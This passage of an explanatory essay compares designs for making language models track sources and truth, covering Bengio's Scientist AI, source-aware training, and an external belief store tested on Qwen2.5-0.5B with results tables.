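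This argument is strong where there are measurements. In the 1970s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. A hidden variable that meant "doctors say stress causes ulcers" would explain the textbooks of the time well, but it wouldn't explain why antibiotics later cured so many patients. The argument is weaker for questions such as what a dead king's motives were. If historians mostly repeat each other, "historians believe X" could explain their books better than X does, and no measurement could distinguish the two explanations. Even if the Explainer is required to propose a variable called X, the Predictor might still use it to mean "historians believe X".

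When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning. He has arguments against it but can't rule it out, and he suggested checking the meanings of the hidden variables against an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. This could catch a variable whose meaning had become bizarre, but it might miss a drift from truth towards common opinion, because an ordinary model may also fail to distinguish the two.

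The 2026 paper proposes better tests, including pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about X or about someone saying X. Researchers could also remove all measurements on one subject from the training data, leaving only what people said about it, including some popular errors. They could then compare the Predictor's answers with the removed measurements. Existing truth directions give some reason for optimism because they carry over to some new kinds of statement, but they don't carry over to others.

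### Contested and moral claims

Bengio and colleagues say the rewriting program only has to record that a certain person said "torture is wrong", and everyone can agree on whether that happened. This is their reply to some critics who worry that the program must take sides in philosophy by deciding whether such a claim can be true. The researchers claim accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false, and they don't promise that the system will discover moral truths.

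This deals with the record but not with the next step, in which the Explainer has to propose the asserted claim itself as a hidden variable. If "torture is wrong" is a claim, the Predictor must give it a probability. If it only expresses an attitude, like "Red is the best color" in the paper's example, there is nothing to give a probability to. The program has to treat the sentence one way or the other, so the design doesn't avoid the philosophical question of whether moral statements are claims.

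In practice, the system could answer narrower questions in place of many moral ones. LawZero says that the Predictor could estimate whether an action would violate a particular moral principle without caring about the principle. People would have to choose the principles, and Bengio thinks they should do this democratically. Contested empirical claims, such as whether a rise in the minimum wage cost jobs, don't raise this problem. The Predictor would assign them a probability, though perhaps not one close to 0 or 1.

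### Whether the separation would govern belief

In Scientist AI, the difference between reports and facts helps determine what the Predictor learns, rather than being a label added to a finished belief. Suppose a user added "Alice decided what to report by flipping a coin" to the *x* in the question. If the Predictor matched its target, the probability of Alice's claim should fall to 1/2, while that of Bob's should stay the same.

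That result would come from approximating a joint distribution, not from looking up a list of Alice's claims. The sources are explicit in the training records, but the Predictor is a neural network and might keep only part of that information, as the model trained with reliability tags seems to have done.

The Explainer makes some reasons explicit when the Predictor answers. In the slower of two modes, it proposes several sets of hidden statements, the Predictor evaluates them, and the system averages the resulting answers. The stated reasons contribute to the answer, unlike Claude's account of carrying the 1. In the faster mode, the network answers directly, and any reasons remain implicit. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the network might contain knowledge that it never puts into words.

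For a fair comparison, researchers could train three networks of the same design on the same text with the same computing power. One would learn from ordinary text, one from text with source labels, and one by the full method. The second network is needed to measure the effect of labels alone, because adding web addresses already makes ordinary training more efficient. Labels may not be enough, since warnings that documents were false mostly had no effect in ordinary training. Researchers could plant some claims that ten sources had checked independently and others that nine sources had copied from a tenth. They could then test the networks on every claim before and after discrediting one source. It would be good evidence for the design if only the third network treated the copied claims as less certain and withdrew the claims that had lost their support.

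### Training a model to name its documents

In 2024 Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues proposed a smaller change called source-aware training. They gave each training document an identifier, trained a model to associate it with the document's contents, and then fine-tuned the model to give the identifier of a supporting document with each answer. In experiments on synthetic data, the model could cite documents it had learned from, with little loss in its ability to predict text, but to do this well it had to be trained on varied forms of the documents. In 2025 Yukun Huang and colleagues extended the idea to real text such as Wikipedia. They restated facts in many ways and trained the model to go from source to fact and from fact to source, which worked better than just attaching an identifier to each document.

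This gives a model a usable record of where it learned a fact, which the weights of ordinary models seem to lack. But the model probably stores that record separately from the belief. It learns one association from "France" to "Paris" and another from that fact to a document, and nothing in the method makes the first depend on the second. If a user said the cited document was forged, the model might still answer "Paris" for the same reasons as before. A single citation also explains little when a fact appears in thousands of documents.

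Source-aware training should be compared with an ordinary transformer paired with a search engine for its training data, since text search is already good at finding documents that state a fact. To improve on search, source-aware training would have to find documents that search misses or identify the ones that taught the model the fact. Researchers could test whether the cited documents taught the model by retraining without them and checking whether it loses the answer more often than when they remove other documents that state the same fact. They could also test whether the model's beliefs depend on the sources it cites by discrediting a document and checking whether the model stops making the claims it learned only from that document.

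### Keeping beliefs in an external store

A third design leaves the model's weights alone and keeps its beliefs in a separate program. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built a small system of this kind. Each entry in its store is a claim, such as that Australia's capital is Canberra, together with a measure of confidence and one of four types of source. The program assigns the type according to how it got the answer, so it doesn't rely on the model's own account. Source and confidence together determine how the system expresses the claim:

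| Source of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Declines to answer | Doubtful | Asserts it |
| A retrieved document | Doubtful | Fairly sure | Asserts it |
| Inference from another claim | Declines to answer | Doubtful | Fairly sure |
| Something the user said | Doubtful | Fairly sure | Fairly sure |

The store also has a rule for corrections. If the system has stored Canberra as Australia's capital with confidence 0.9 and a user insists on Sydney, it keeps Canberra unless a document in its collection supports the user. If its confidence is 0.6, it accepts Sydney even when a document supports Canberra. If it has no stored belief on the subject, it accepts whatever the user says. It logs each change and each correction it rejects.

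Cochinescu first tested the system on a simulated model of an invented world, with errors planted in the model's knowledge. The second test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, and the capitals and continents of 60 countries. A program generated 120 conversations in which half of the users' statements and corrections were false. Cochinescu also tested versions of the system with some parts switched off (ablations) to show what each part contributed.

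| Measure | Simulated model | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims asserted confidently: full system | 9.4% | 1.82% |
| The same, without source types | 14.1% | 3.05% |
| The same, asserting every answer | 31.5% | 8.7% |
| Self-contradictions: with a store | 0% | 0% |
| Self-contradictions: without a store | 6.5% | 2.9% |

On the real model, the confidence thresholds accounted for most of the drop in confident errors. Source types reduced them by another 1.2 percentage points, less than the two points Cochinescu had set in advance as a meaningful difference. The store improved consistency by slightly less than the target, partly because the model was already set to give the same answer each time.

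The source types also had a drawback, because the rule against asserting inferences made the system hedge where it had little reason to. The system gave 660 answers in its "fairly sure" wording, and about 97% of them were correct. Of the 660, 609 were inferences, mostly easy ones from a capital to its continent. A version that used only confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.65, though the margins of error overlap.

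The system accepted 87.5% of true corrections and 42% of false ones, but many of these concerned subjects on which it had no belief, where it accepts everything. When a correction contradicted a stored belief, it accepted 12 of 27 true ones and 19 of 131 false ones. Most of that difference comes from the document collection, which covered 34 of the 60 countries and had only one outdated entry, so the same rule would do worse with a worse collection.

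How the system measured confidence mattered more than its source types. Its AUROC was 0.41, apparently worse than guessing, when it relied on the probability of the words in an answer, and 0.66 when it relied on how often the model repeated the answer in eight further attempts. But with only 60 facts, chance could explain either result.

Every time the system admitted a mistake, the log contained a matching change, as the program guarantees. But the admission had the form "I said *u*, it is *v*", and in 10 of 31 cases the system had stored *u* without saying it earlier in that conversation.

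The store governs the system's answers, because the program checks it before asking the model, but it doesn't govern what the model itself believes. If the store changed Australia's capital to Sydney, a direct question would get the new answer, but the model might still tell a lobbyist to go to Canberra, because its weights would be unchanged. The records are also too coarse for the problem of the discredited source. An entry can show that a user supplied a claim but not which user, so the system couldn't find everything Alice had told it. Unlike Doyle's justifications, an entry for an inferred claim doesn't name the premises behind it.

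Cochinescu's version without a store is a weak baseline because it has no memory of earlier answers. A better baseline would be the same language model with the earlier conversations and the documents in its prompt, since transformers can track some sources in a prompt without an added program. The store would need to outperform this baseline when the history is long, many people have contributed to it, and one of them turns out to have been wrong.
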